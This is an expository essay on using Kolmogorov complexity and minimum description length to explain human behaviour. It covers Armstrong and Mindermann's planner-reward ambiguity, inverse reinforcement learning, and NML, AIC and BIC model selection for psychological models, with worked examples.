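# Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of how well models explain human behaviour, and its limits

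## Policies, planners, rewards and description length

Kolmogorov complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. It gives a precise form to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts equally well. If two models both reproduce what a person does, the one with the shorter program is better by this measure.

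How useful this score is depends on what the model is for. Someone who buys a gym membership in January and stops going in February may have wanted to exercise but lacked the will, or she may have wanted only the pleasant feeling of signing up. Both explanations predict the same gym visits, but only the first implies that something went wrong.

Researchers in artificial intelligence face this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the usual reasons for inferring wants instead of only imitating behaviour: the machine may have to outperform people, work in new surroundings, or be intelligible to its users. Most of these methods assume that people choose optimally, or optimally apart from random noise. But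 people also make systematic errors, so an observer must use the same behaviour to infer both what they want and how they turn those wants into actions.

### An agent with two buttons

Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes a very simple agent for which the difficulty already arises. The agent, H, can press either of two buttons, B(0) and B(1). Only an outside observer can press a third button, X. H starts by pressing B(0) each turn. If the observer presses X, H switches to B(1), and another press of X switches it back to B(0). H does nothing else, and it shuts off after a large number of turns.

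A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The only feature of the situation that matters for H is whether the observer has pressed X an even or an odd number of times so far. H's policy therefore has two lines, π(even) = B(0) and π(odd) = B(1).

A *reward*, R, is a function that scores each action in each situation by how much the agent wants it. Armstrong and Mindermann let the scores run from −1 to 1. A *planner*, p, is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. It contains everything that lies between wanting and doing: skill, foresight, false beliefs, biases. A fully rational planner returns whichever policy earns the most reward. A human planner presumably often returns something else. A planner and a reward are *compatible* with π if together they yield it,

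p(R) = π,

and such a pair is a *decomposition* of the policy.

Armstrong offers three natural readings of H, and each corresponds to a decomposition.

| Reading | What H wants | What the planner does | What X would be in a human life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | B(0), always | Picks the wanted button while the count of X is even, the other button while it is odd | Coercive brain surgery |
| Released | B(1), always | Picks the unwanted button while the count is even, the wanted one while it is odd | Release from annoying social obligations |
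| Always rational | B(0) while the count is even, B(1) while it is odd | Always picks the wanted button | A switch for which button gives pleasure |

In every row p(R) = π. Watching H for longer is no help, since π already covers every situation H can meet.

Behaviour does rule out some pairs of planner and reward. A fully rational planner with a constant desire for B(0) would press B(0) forever, so one press of X refutes that pair. Armstrong and Mindermann work through a similar case with a human, in which every state of the world includes a switch. On one side of the switch the human follows their own policy, and on the other they follow a policy that serves a reward chosen by a manipulator. Two candidate planners and two candidate rewards make four pairs, and three of them fit the behaviour. One of those three is odd, because in it the manipulator overrides the human's rationality but,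 by coincidence, in exactly the way that serves what the human wants on that side of the switch. Behaviour cannot rule out a reward on its own, however, because Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward.

Readers of Armstrong's post questioned the word "natural". One asked why he chose these three rewards and not a constant reward that neither button affects, or the total number of presses of either button. The question is fair. The readings look natural because people know about surgery, obligations and pleasure, and H contains none of these. Another reader thought the example leaves out the facts that would settle it. If H were a living thing whose biological fitness fell whenever the count of X was odd, one could call the effect of X damage and prefer the overridden reading. A biologist may well decide this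 way, but doing so requires a further premise, not contained in π, that links lowered fitness to a thwarted want.

A single action is compatible with even more combinations of planner and reward than a whole policy is. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, kings and tens, and Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. He has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. If she wants money and goes by the odds, calling is the right move, since Bob probably has the weaker hand. Calling is also right if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other, but they lead to the same action because Alice's beliefs, which are part of the planner, differ too. Further observation could help distinguish the two explanations, for instance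 if Alice played a hand knowing Bob's cards, though Armstrong and Mindermann caution that people who judge one another in this way already bring many assumptions with them.

No such remedy is possible with H. This is the reason for assuming that the observer knows the person's entire policy. Nobody knows anyone's entire policy, but the assumption separates ambiguity that comes from too little data from ambiguity that would remain even with all possible data.

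### The length of the shortest program

If behaviour is not enough to choose among the compatible planner-reward pairs, it might be possible to choose by simplicity. This requires a measure of simplicity that applies to policies, planners and rewards, and Kolmogorov complexity is general enough.

Fix a universal programming language, that is, one able to express any computation. The complexity K(x) of an object x is then

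K(x) = min { |q| : U(q) = x },

where U is the machine that runs the language, q ranges over programs, and |q| is the length of q in bits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of ten thousand 1s in a row. A loop that prints "1" does the job, and the only sizeable thing to specify is the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits.

For almost every sequence of ten thousand fair coin tosses, the shortest description is about as long as the sequence itself, because there are far fewer short programs than sequences. Fewer than one string in 2^k of a given length has a description more than k bits shorter than itself. For k = 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand.

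Human choices will usually fall somewhere between the two. Take a commuter who goes by tram nine days in ten and by bus on the tenth, with no further pattern. For independent choices between two options, where one option has probability θ, the cost per choice approaches

H(θ) = −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ).

With θ = 0.9, this is about 0.47 bits a day. A thousand days of commuting therefore take about 470 bits plus overhead, compared with 1,000 bits if both options were equally likely.

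The definition extends from strings to functions. K of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes its output for every input, to any requested precision. K(π), K(p) and K(R) are therefore defined, as is K(p, R), the length of the shortest program that computes both the planner and the reward. K(π) is very small for H.

*Conditional complexity*, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. In the limiting case, which *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) mentions, an object has no information content given itself, because one fixed program copies any input to the output. H's behaviour is a less trivial case. Suppose the observer tosses a coin each turn to decide whether to press X. The record of H's presses is then as random as the tosses, and its complexity over N turns is about N bits. But given the record of X, a line or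 two of code regenerates every press H made, because all the randomness came from the observer.

Conditional complexity also allows some useful bookkeeping. Complexities add, as Grünwald and Vitányi explain: up to a constant, K(x, y) equals K(x) + K(y | x*), where x* is the shortest program for x. Now, any compatible pair yields the policy in one fixed step, by applying p to R. It follows that, again up to a constant,

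K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*).

The complexity of the behaviour itself, K(π), is the same for every compatible planner-reward pair. One pair can therefore be simpler than another only through K(p, R | π*), the number of bits needed to single out a pair given the shortest description of the behaviour. For some absurd pairs, this number is close to zero.

All of this depends on the choice of programming language, though less than one might fear. The *invariance theorem* states that for any two universal languages there is a constant C such that, for every object x,

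|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C.

The constant C depends on the two languages, not on x. The proof uses a translator from Java to LISP, written in LISP. Putting this translator in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x, so the LISP complexity exceeds the Java complexity by at most the length of the translator. A translator from LISP to Java, written in Java, gives the corresponding bound on the Java complexity. The same result holds for conditional complexity, as *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out.

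The invariance theorem supports claims about how complexity grows as objects get longer. Grünwald and Vitányi consider it not very meaningful to claim that one particular object has a complexity of an exact number of bits. This limits claims about a person's planner and reward, because together they are one particular object and the theorem's additive constant can be arbitrarily large.

The last property is that K is *uncomputable*, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to use the measure. No program can take an arbitrary string and print its complexity. If one could, then another program, of some fixed length c, could accept a number m, search through the integers in order, and print the first whose complexity is at least m. But that program together with m would describe the integer in only about c + 2 log₂ m bits. For large m this is far less than m, which contradicts the integer's having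 complexity of at least m. The argument is related to an old paradox about "the least natural number that cannot be described in less than twenty words", a phrase that describes the number in thirteen words.

Any compression program, such as gzip, can still give an upper bound on a string's complexity K. The bound is the length of the compressed string plus the length of the decompressor. A longer search may find a shorter description, but in general nobody can tell whether the best one so far is close to the shortest.

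### What it means to explain behaviour

People may mean several different things when they say that a model "explains" behaviour, and much of the disagreement about simplicity comes from switching between these meanings.

Predicting a person's next choice requires neither a planner nor a reward. A table that lists π predicts H perfectly, and a statistical model of the commuter can assign a 90 per cent probability to her taking the tram without representing why she prefers it.

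A model can also compress the record of choices, which means describing it in fewer bits. Compression is closely related to prediction, because if a model gives probability P to what a person did, a code exists that records it in about −log₂ P bits. Under the commuter's model, recording a tram day takes 0.15 bits and a bus day 3.3. The record is shorter when the model gives higher probabilities to the choices the person made. But compression and prediction still differ, because a program that only lists last year's choices describes that year completely without forecasting tomorrow's choice.

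Attribution means telling the choices a person wanted from the choices that were mistakes. It requires separating the planner from the reward, because a mistake is a gap between what p does with R and what would have served R best. The three readings of H predict behaviour and compress the record equally well, since all of them yield the same π, but they contradict each other about which choices were mistakes. While the count of X is odd, every press is a failure on the overridden reading and a success on the released one. Anyone who wanted to help H at that moment would have to press X again if H were overridden, and leave it alone if H were released.

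Steinhardt and Evans raise the same worry about inverse reinforcement learning in general. In their view, machine learning is good at modelling observed signals accurately but less helpful for determining whether a model's unobserved variables are correct. The commuter's record shows which trams and buses she took, but not what she wanted.

H is a toy example, so we should be careful about generalizing from it. Its policy fits on two lines, and its three readings are all so short that their lengths could hardly settle anything. A human policy is enormous, so one might hope that the true split into wants and mistakes would be much shorter than its rivals, as a true physical law is shorter than a table of measurements. Armstrong writes that he too at first thought Kolmogorov complexity might help. Suppose someone found the shortest description of everything a person does across a great many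 tasks. Would it also predict the person's future choices, and would it show which choices the person wanted and which were mistakes?

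## How description length scores a model of behaviour over many tasks

The case for description length is strongest when a model has to explain a person's behaviour across many different tasks. Someone who skips the gym, overspends and files her taxes late may have either unusual preferences about exercise, money and taxes, or ordinary preferences and a general habit of giving too much weight to the present. The second account is shorter because it includes the habit only once. To compare the accounts precisely, we need to add the length of each model to the length of a description of the behaviour it leaves unexplained.

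### The two-part code

A *two-part code* first describes a model and then describes the data with the model's help. Its length is

L(H) + L(D | H),

where H is the model (for "hypothesis"), D is the data, L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the model, and L(D | H) is the number of bits needed to state the data for someone who already has the model. The principle of *minimum description length* (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the model with the smallest sum. Li and Vitanyi (1997) describe it as a computable approximation to a method that nobody can compute.

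Recording the tram commuter's 100 bus days in 1,000 takes about 470 bits. If both sides have the weather record, a rule that she takes the bus when it rains might take 30 bits. If the rule is wrong on only five days, listing those days takes about 53 bits, so the total falls to 83. Explaining the five days, perhaps by a dentist's appointment or a broken tram, would probably take more than the 53 bits it saves, so under the principle the model should leave them unexplained.

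If a person made every choice by tossing a coin, no model would describe her behaviour more briefly than a plain record of her choices.

The two-part code can also be read in terms of probability. A model that gives probability P to the data can encode them in about −log₂ P bits. If we also give each model a prior probability of 2^(−L(H)), the model with the shortest total length is the most probable one given the data. Each bit of difference in total length between two models changes the odds between them by a factor of two.

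Counting a model's length can help limit overfitting. In *Parsimonious Inference*, Duersch and Catanach (2021) fitted polynomials of degree 20 to twelve data points, so each curve had more adjustable coefficients than there were points. Standard training produced curves that followed the points too confidently, even when the researchers used a thousand extra points to decide when to stop training. Their own method subtracts the model's description length from its gain in predictive information, and it found much simpler curves among the same polynomials. Human choices are very different from polynomials, but a reward with a separate clause for every odd thing a person did would overfit in a similar way.

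### Three scores for a planner

Suppose a person faces tasks 1 to k, and the observer explains her behaviour with one planner p and a separate reward Rᵢ for each task. The observer can score this model in at least three ways.

**Reward length.** The simplest score is K(R | p), the number of bits needed to describe what she wants on a task (the reward R), given the planner p. The score is most useful on a task that was not used to build the planner. If the planner captures how she makes decisions, a short reward should account for her behaviour on the new task. The score omits the planner's own length, so it cannot be used alone.

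**Exact total.** The obvious repair is to add the planner:

K(p) + Σ K(Rᵢ | p).

This sum counts the planner once but includes a separate reward for each of the k tasks. It applies when the model reproduces her behaviour exactly, so that p(Rᵢ) equals her policy on every task. Because each reward is described independently, if she wants money on all ten tasks, the sum includes the description of wanting money ten times. A joint program would need that description only once, so the exact total can overstate the length of the best joint description.

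**Total with corrections.** Nobody has a model that reproduces a person's behaviour exactly. A more realistic score lets the model make mistakes and adds the bits needed to correct them:

K(p) + Σ K(Rᵢ | p) + Σ Eᵢ,

where Eᵢ is the length of the corrections on task i. This is a two-part code. The planner and the rewards form the model, and the corrections are the description of the data with the model's help.

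The corrections are easy to price for yes-or-no choices. If the model gets m out of n choices wrong, one can state the number m and then say which m choices they are, which takes

Eᵢ = log₂(n + 1) + log₂ (n choose m)

bits. For eight mistakes in 200 choices this is about 53 bits. For 40 mistakes it is about 148 bits, which is already most of the 200 bits that a plain list of the choices would take.

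Duersch and Catanach use an objective with a similar structure. They take the information gained about the observed outcomes, then subtract the information in the description of the model family and the information gained by fitting the model's parameters. These three terms correspond only roughly to the corrections that the model makes unnecessary, the planner and the rewards, because their method averages over many plausible models instead of settling on one.

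### Why a good planner should leave short rewards

The woman in the earlier example buys a gym membership in January and then skips twenty visits in February. An observer assumes that she wants to be fit and does what she wants, apart from random slips with probability 0.2. On this model, each skipped visit takes 2.3 bits to record, so all twenty take 46. If the observer adds a clause to her reward saying that she prefers to stay at home in February, the skipped visits take only 6 bits. The description in which she did not want to go in February is therefore shorter overall if the clause takes fewer than 40 bits.

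A planner that gives extra weight to immediate effort shortens the description just as much without the clause. It predicts that she will sign up, because the effort is still far away, and that she will skip the visits when the effort is near. Her reward then only has to include her wish to be fit. The same planner can also shorten the description of how she saves money and files her tax return, where an observer without it would have to add another clause to each reward.

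The case for short rewards therefore depends on errors being *systematic*, meaning that they recur in the same form. Random slips have no pattern, so no planner can shorten their description by much. Armstrong and Mindermann note that if an observer treats all errors as random noise, repeated suboptimal actions distort the inference about rewards. They describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who infer short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting (a particular form of impatience) together with preferences.

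Anchoring is another example. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. If the planner is perfectly rational, the reward for each good has to include a strange taste for paying more when one's number ends in high digits. Building anchoring into the planner removes the need to include the digits in every reward.

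Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have treated the reward as the compact part of the model from the beginning. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) states that all of reinforcement learning, the study of how machines can learn to maximise reward, presupposes that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Gradient's *Learning from humans* credits the phrase to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the inverse problem in 2000.

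One of Abbeel and Ng's experiments shows how large the difference in length can be. A simulated expert moves around a grid of 128 by 128 cells, with four possible moves in each cell. Listing the expert's move for every cell takes two bits per cell, or 32,768 bits. The reward depends only on which of 64 larger blocks the expert is in, and each block has a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward. Specifying which blocks carry a reward takes about 30 bits. If the size of each reward takes ten bits, the whole reward function takes roughly 100 bits. The planner and the rules of the grid add to this, but they stay the same when the rewards change.

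The reward also transfers more easily to new conditions. In the experiment, a move fails 30 per cent of the time and sends the expert in a random direction. If that rate rose, the best move might change in many cells, and the list of moves would be out of date. The reward would still be correct, and the planner could work out the new moves from it. Similarly, Abbeel and Ng observe that copying an expert's path along a highway would not work because the traffic is different each time, whereas a safe distance and a reasonable speed are desirable in any traffic.

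This experiment favours short rewards by design, because the researchers built the rewards to be sparse and gave the expert the best possible policy. There is also some evidence from living creatures. Abbeel and Ng mention that the "minimum jerk" principle, roughly that limbs move as smoothly as possible, explains limb movements in primates. But they add that researchers usually construct such rewards by hand. Reaching for an object is also much simpler than choosing a career.

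Researchers also needed a preference for simple rewards to make the inference work. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many rewards can make the same observed policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell therefore looked for a reward that separates the observed policy as clearly as possible from other policies. As The Gradient explains, they also penalised large rewards, which favours rewards that are zero in most situations. This penalty depends on the size of the rewards rather than the length of a program, but it also favours a reward with few parts.

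A compact reward that leads to good performance may still be the wrong one. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from the car in front. The value of a policy π is then

w · μ(π),

where w is the list of weights and μ(π) is the list of how much of each feature the policy can expect to accumulate, with later amounts counting for less. If a machine matches the expert's μ, it does as well as the expert whatever the weights are. The algorithm works by matching μ, and Abbeel and Ng say plainly that it does not necessarily recover the expert's reward.

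### An example with ten tasks

Now take an invented person who makes 200 yes-or-no choices on each task. An observer considers three models of her behaviour.

The first model is a table of her choices, which takes 200 bits per task. The second is a perfectly rational planner, which takes 100 bits once. The rewards have to account for all her oddities, and they take another 150 bits per task. The third is a planner that includes her biases, which takes 400 bits once. It then needs only 70 bits per task, which could be 17 bits for the reward and 53 bits to correct eight wrong predictions.

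| Model | Total for k tasks | 1 task | 4 tasks | 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of choices | 200k | 200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Rational planner, long rewards | 100 + 150k | 250 | 700 | 1,600 |
| Biased planner, short rewards | 400 + 70k | 470 | 680 | 1,100 |

For one task, the table is shortest, and the biased planner takes more than twice as many bits. This is the right result, because two hundred choices on a single task are too little evidence for an elaborate theory of someone's biases. The rational planner matches the table at two tasks and is shortest at three. From four tasks onwards, the biased planner is shortest, and its lead over the rational planner grows by 80 bits with each additional task.

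A planner that takes A more bits than another but saves B bits on each task gives a shorter total only when the number of tasks, k, is greater than A/B. Here A is 300 and B is 80, so the biased planner gives a shorter total than the rational one only when there are at least four tasks. Counting the planner's length gives some protection against inventing a new bias for every surprising choice, because a bias that helps on only one task usually takes more bits to state than it saves.

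How many tasks the biased planner needs to take the lead depends heavily on how predictable the person is. The planner above made only eight mistakes in 200 choices. If it made 40 mistakes per task, with the same 17-bit reward, each task would take 165 bits, only 35 fewer than the table, and the planner would need twelve tasks to make up for its 400 bits.

Short rewards also matter for prediction, because an observer can learn them from fewer choices. There are about 131,000 strings of 17 bits, and a yes-or-no choice can at best rule out half of the remaining candidates, so identifying one reward takes at least 17 choices. In practice it will take more, since some choices are mistakes, but this could still leave most of the choices in an eleventh task of 200 for the model to predict. A reward that needs 150 bits takes at least 150 choices to learn, which leaves at most 50 to predict. The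 table doesn't help predict any choices in the eleventh task.

### What the score presumes

The comparison assumes that one planner serves for all tasks. If the observer needed a new biased planner for each task, the total for ten tasks would be 4,700 bits instead of 1,100. People are probably somewhere between these two cases. The same woman may be impatient about exercise and patient about her pension. A planner with an adjustable degree of impatience could describe both behaviours with a few more bits per task. If the setting took ten bits per task, the total for ten tasks would rise from 1,100 to 1,200 bits, and the biased planner would still have the shortest description.

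The observer must also decide what counts as a task, since behaviour isn't already divided into tasks. One could treat a whole life as a single task with one enormous reward function. Describing a recurring bias once would still save bits, but the observer could no longer test a planner by carrying it over to a new task.

This method also assumes that the language stays fixed. *Grünwald 2004 (part 5)*, a set of course notes on Grünwald's MDL tutorial, explains that a two-part code needs one scheme for encoding hypotheses and, for each hypothesis, another for encoding the data. An observer who chose these schemes after seeing the results could assign a one-bit code to a favourite planner. More refined methods, such as normalised maximum likelihood, remove part of this freedom.

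The choice of language can decide a close comparison, even when it is made in good faith. At four tasks the biased planner leads by only 20 bits, which on the probabilistic reading is odds of about a million to one. A language in which the biased planner took 425 bits instead of 400 would still put the rational planner ahead. At ten tasks the lead is 500 bits, and it would take a much stranger language to reverse it. Duersch and Catanach propose comparing several languages and giving less weight to those that the others can simulate only with long programs. They accept that the choice of which languages to compare is still subjective.

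The language must also be formal, because a reward that looks short in English may be very long as a program. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a driver's true reward is perhaps "personal happiness". That is only two words, but they point out that happiness is hard in practice to write as a function of the situations a driver can be in.

The score is most informative when the rival models predict different choices. In the example, the biased planner allows eight errors per task and the other two models allow none, and the length of the corrections reflects that difference. More data would also help, since a planner with the wrong biases would need more and more corrections. But if two models predict the same choices on every task, they need the same corrections, so their scores can differ only through the lengths of the planner and the rewards.

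## Code lengths that can be computed for psychological models

The planners and rewards in the ten-task example had invented lengths, because nobody can compute the real ones. Psychologists who want to compare models by description length therefore replace the universal programming language with a narrower one, in which a computer can always find the shortest description of the data. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, acknowledges that, as a result, some regular sequences will no longer compress.

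The digits of π are one of his examples of a regular sequence. Suppose someone faces a long series of choices between a risky and a safe option, and takes the risk whenever the next digit of π is odd. A short program can reproduce her choices, however many she makes. But if a psychologist's models allow only a fixed probability of taking the risk, her choices will look like coin tosses.

### Paying for flexibility

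Most psychological models have parameters that researchers adjust to fit each person, such as how likely the person is to take a risk. Researchers can record a person's choices in the fewest bits by using the parameter values that fit those choices best. Myung, Navarro and Pitt (2006) explain in *Model selection by normalized maximum likelihood* that this does not give a usable code on its own, because the best values depend on the choices. Someone who has not seen the choices does not know the values and so cannot decode the message.

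A two-part code gets round this by stating the parameter values first, but its length then depends on the scheme for encoding them. *Normalised maximum likelihood* (NML) needs no such scheme. It takes the best-fit probability of the observed data and divides it by the sum of the best-fit probabilities of all the data sets that could have occurred. In bits, the length is

L(x) = −log₂ P(x | θ̂(x)) + log₂ Σ P(y | θ̂(y)),

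where x is the observed data, θ̂(x) is the set of parameter values that fits x best, and the sum runs over every possible data set y. The first term measures how badly the model fits. The second is a charge for flexibility, and it is the same whichever data set turns up.

The complexity penalty is the number of bits by which the NML code is longer than the unusable best-fit code. Another code could have a smaller excess for some data sets, but only with a larger excess for others, since the probabilities of all data sets must add up to one. NML therefore has the smallest possible worst-case excess.

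A model without parameters makes a single prediction, so its best-fit probabilities sum to 1 across all possible sequences and its complexity penalty is zero. A model flexible enough to fit every sequence of ten yes-or-no choices perfectly has a penalty of 10 bits, because each of the 1,024 possible sequences has a best-fit probability of 1, and log₂ 1,024 is 10. Listing the choices directly also takes 10 bits, so the model doesn't shorten the description despite its perfect fit.

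### Ten risky or safe choices

Suppose a person makes ten choices between a risky and a safe option. One model assumes she picks either option with equal probability. It has no parameters, and its code length is 10 bits whatever she chooses. A second model assumes she has a fixed probability of taking the risk, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. For ten choices, the sum of best-fit probabilities is about 4.66, a figure Myung and colleagues also give. The penalty for the model's flexibility is the base-2 logarithm of that sum, or 2.22 bits.

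| Risky choices out of ten | Chooses at random | Has some fixed tendency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 bits | 12.22 bits |
| 7 | 10 bits | 11.03 bits |
| 8 | 10 bits | 9.44 bits |
| 10 | 10 bits | 2.22 bits |

With seven risky choices, the second model fits better, at 8.81 bits before the penalty for its flexibility, but the improvement is smaller than the penalty. With eight, the improvement exceeds the penalty by 0.56 bits, which corresponds to odds of only about three to two. Someone who tossed a coin would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about one time in nine. The person who follows π takes the risk on seven of the first ten digits, so the method classifies her choices as random.

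A longer record makes it easier to distinguish a fixed tendency from random choice. If someone takes the risk 70 times in 100, the code length is about 92 bits under the fixed tendency and 100 bits under random choice. The penalty for flexibility has risen only to 3.7 bits, while the gain in fit is ten times what it was with the shorter record.

The same arithmetic can test whether one trait explains behaviour on two tasks. Fitting a separate tendency to each task adds 2.22 bits per task to the code length, while fitting a single tendency to all twenty choices adds 2.65 bits. If a person takes eight risks out of ten on both tasks, the total code length is 17.1 bits with a shared tendency and 18.9 with separate ones. If she takes eight risks on one task and two on the other, the total is still 18.9 bits with separate tendencies but rises to 22.7 with a shared one, which is worse than the 20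 bits for random choice.

Myung and colleagues apply this kind of comparison to learning curves from a well-known experiment in which people learned to sort objects into categories of varying difficulty. Researchers had usually judged by eye which curves were alike. Myung and colleagues instead treat each way of grouping the curves as a model and choose the grouping that gives the data the highest NML probability.

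### Why counting parameters is not enough

The sum over all possible data sets soon becomes long, and for continuous data it becomes an integral. Psychologists have therefore mostly used an approximation for large samples, which Rissanen derived in 1996:

−ln P(x | θ̂) + (k/2) ln(n/2π) + ln ∫ √det I(θ) dθ.

Here k is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. The logarithms are natural, so dividing the result by 0.693 converts it to bits. I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how much the model's predictions change when its parameters change slightly. The integral therefore depends on how the parameters enter the model's formula and on the range of values they may take.

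*Counting probability distributions* (Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt, 2000) treats a model as a region in the space of all probability distributions. The integral is the volume of this region. It roughly counts how many different predictions the model can make, where two parameter settings count as one if we could not tell them apart using data.

The two most familiar alternatives leave out the integral. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are

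AIC = −2 ln P(x | θ̂) + 2k,

BIC = −2 ln P(x | θ̂) + k ln n.

Lower AIC and BIC scores are better. Both criteria penalise a model only for its number of parameters, but BIC's penalty per parameter grows with the amount of data. Halving the scores and converting them to bits makes them comparable with code lengths. For the fixed tendency and ten choices, the penalty is 1.44 bits under AIC, 1.66 under BIC, 1.99 under the large-sample formula and 2.22 under exact NML. All four favour the fixed tendency at eight risky choices and reject it at seven.

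NML can rank models differently from AIC and BIC when two models have the same number of parameters but differ in flexibility. A third model of the ten choices assumes that the person's tendency to take the risk is at least one half. Like the second model, it has one parameter, so AIC and BIC penalise the two equally. But the third model can fit fewer data sets well, so its NML penalty is only 1.50 bits. If she takes the risk eight times, its total code length is 8.7 bits, which is shorter than that of the model with an unrestricted tendency. If she takes it twice, the total is 11.5 bits, and the unrestricted model gives the shorter code.

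The large-sample formula requires the best-fitting values to lie clearly inside the permitted range and the integral to be finite. The first condition fails for someone who takes the risk all ten times, because her best-fitting tendency is exactly 1, the top of the range.

### Recovering the model that produced the data

One way to test a selection method is to generate artificial data from a known model and see whether the method picks that model. *Toward a Method of Selecting Among Computational Models of Cognition* (Pitt, Myung and Zhang, 2002) uses the large-sample formula to choose between rival models of cognition. *The Use of MDL to Select among Computational Models of Cognition* (Myung, Pitt and colleagues) draws partly on the same work and reports how often MDL picked the right model.

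Their first pair of models describes how people combine two sources of information. Suppose a listener has to decide whether a speaker said "ba" or "da". The lips support "ba" with strength θ, and the sound supports it with strength λ. According to the linear integration model, the probability of answering "ba" is the average,

(θ + λ)/2.

According to the fuzzy logical model, it is

θλ / [θλ + (1 − θ)(1 − λ)].

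If both sources have a strength of 0.9, the linear model gives 0.9, while the fuzzy logical model gives 0.99 because sources that agree reinforce each other in that model. Both models have one parameter for each level of each source, so AIC and BIC penalize them equally, and their scores differ only by fit.

The second pair of models concerns categorisation. In the generalised context model, people compare a new object with the examples they remember, while in the prototype model they compare it with one typical member of each category. These two models also have the same number of parameters. The table gives the percentage of artificial data sets for which each method selected the model that had generated the data.

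| Model that generated the data | Sample size | AIC or BIC | MDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy logical | 20 | 100% | 89% |
| Linear integration | 20 | 49% | 100% |
| Fuzzy logical | 150 | 100% | 100% |
| Linear integration | 150 | 83% | 100% |
| Generalised context | 20 | 98% | 96% |
| Prototype | 20 | 85% | 93% |
| Generalised context | 150 | 99% | 99% |
| Prototype | 150 | 99% | 99% |

With small samples from the linear model, AIC and BIC did no better than chance, because the fuzzy logical model was flexible enough to fit the noise in those samples. By the geometric measure, the fuzzy logical model can produce about 6,200 distinguishable distributions for every one from the linear model, which gives it an extra penalty of 12.6 bits. That penalty also caused MDL's mistakes. In 11 per cent of the small samples from the fuzzy logical model, that model's better fit was not enough to offset the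 penalty. If each model is equally likely to be the source, MDL was still right more often overall, in about 95 per cent of small samples compared with 75 per cent for AIC and BIC.

The advantage nearly vanished for the categorisation models. The more flexible of the two can produce only about 1.8 distributions for each one its rival can produce, so counting parameters misses little of the difference in flexibility. The simulations support using MDL when models differ greatly in flexibility and data are scarce. In all of them, however, the true model was among the candidates, which researchers studying real people cannot assume.

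Comparing Fechner's and Stevens's laws shows a limitation of the method. Both laws relate the physical intensity x of a stimulus, such as the brightness of a light, to its felt intensity y. Fechner's law is y = a ln(x + b) and Stevens's is y = axᵇ, so each has two parameters. But when a is positive, Fechner's curve always flattens as the stimulus grows, while Stevens's flattens if b is below 1, is straight if b equals 1, and steepens if b is above 1.

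Hanson and Fu's *Applications of MDL to Selected Families of Models* summarises Pitt and colleagues' results with artificial data generated from Stevens's law and Fechner's law. Selection by fit alone overwhelmingly favoured Stevens's law, even when Fechner's law had generated the data. The full MDL formula selected the law that had generated the data.

To get this result, however, Pitt and colleagues had to limit the exponent b, which they let run from 0 to 3. Without a limit on b, the integral for Fechner's law is still finite, but the integral for Stevens's law is infinite, which makes its penalty infinite too. The upper limit of 3 is reasonable, but it does not come from the formula. If all the stimuli are stronger than one unit, raising the limit to 6 would add more than one bit to the penalty for Stevens's law, which could reverse a close result. Economists use similar power and logarithmic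 curves to describe the value people place on money, so a study of risky choice can have the same problem.

### How much a good fit is worth

Psychologists had often reported a close fit as evidence for a theory without reporting how flexible the theory was. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), argue that this is a mistake because a good fit does not show which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, or whether any other result was likely.

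NML supplies much of the first piece of information, since a theory that can fit almost anything gets a large complexity penalty. Economists use a related idea to measure how restrictive a model is. The third piece is harder to supply. Suppose ten people each choose between £50 and £5, and all of them take the £50. A theory that people always prefer more money has no parameters and encodes these choices in zero bits, while a model of random choice needs ten. The theory's prediction was risky when compared with all 1,024 possible sequences, but nobody expected anyone to take the £5, so the experiment hardly tested the theory.

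Vanpaemel (2020) argues in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior* that a theory gains strong support only from a test it could plausibly have failed. His approach compares the theory's predictions, made before the data come in, with a separate statement of which outcomes were plausible. That statement has to come from knowledge of the subject, and NML has no way to include it.

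Rodgers and Rowe disputed that good fits had misled psychology, and offered six examples of lasting theories that had begun with good fits alone, including Kepler's account of planetary motion. In *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answer that it was easy to see how data might have contradicted Kepler, and that the three examples from psychology were flawed. They seem right about Kepler, since an ellipse rules out most of the paths a planet might take.

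### What the method guarantees

Grünwald claims that MDL protects against overfitting without extra devices and makes sense even when none of the candidate models is true. The second claim matters for human behaviour because every model of it leaves something out. Grünwald and Navarro note in *NML, Bayes and True Distributions* that NML in particular has a justification that does not assume any true distribution behind the data. NML guarantees a limit on code length in the worst case, which is weaker than guaranteeing that the shortest code comes from the process that produced the choices.

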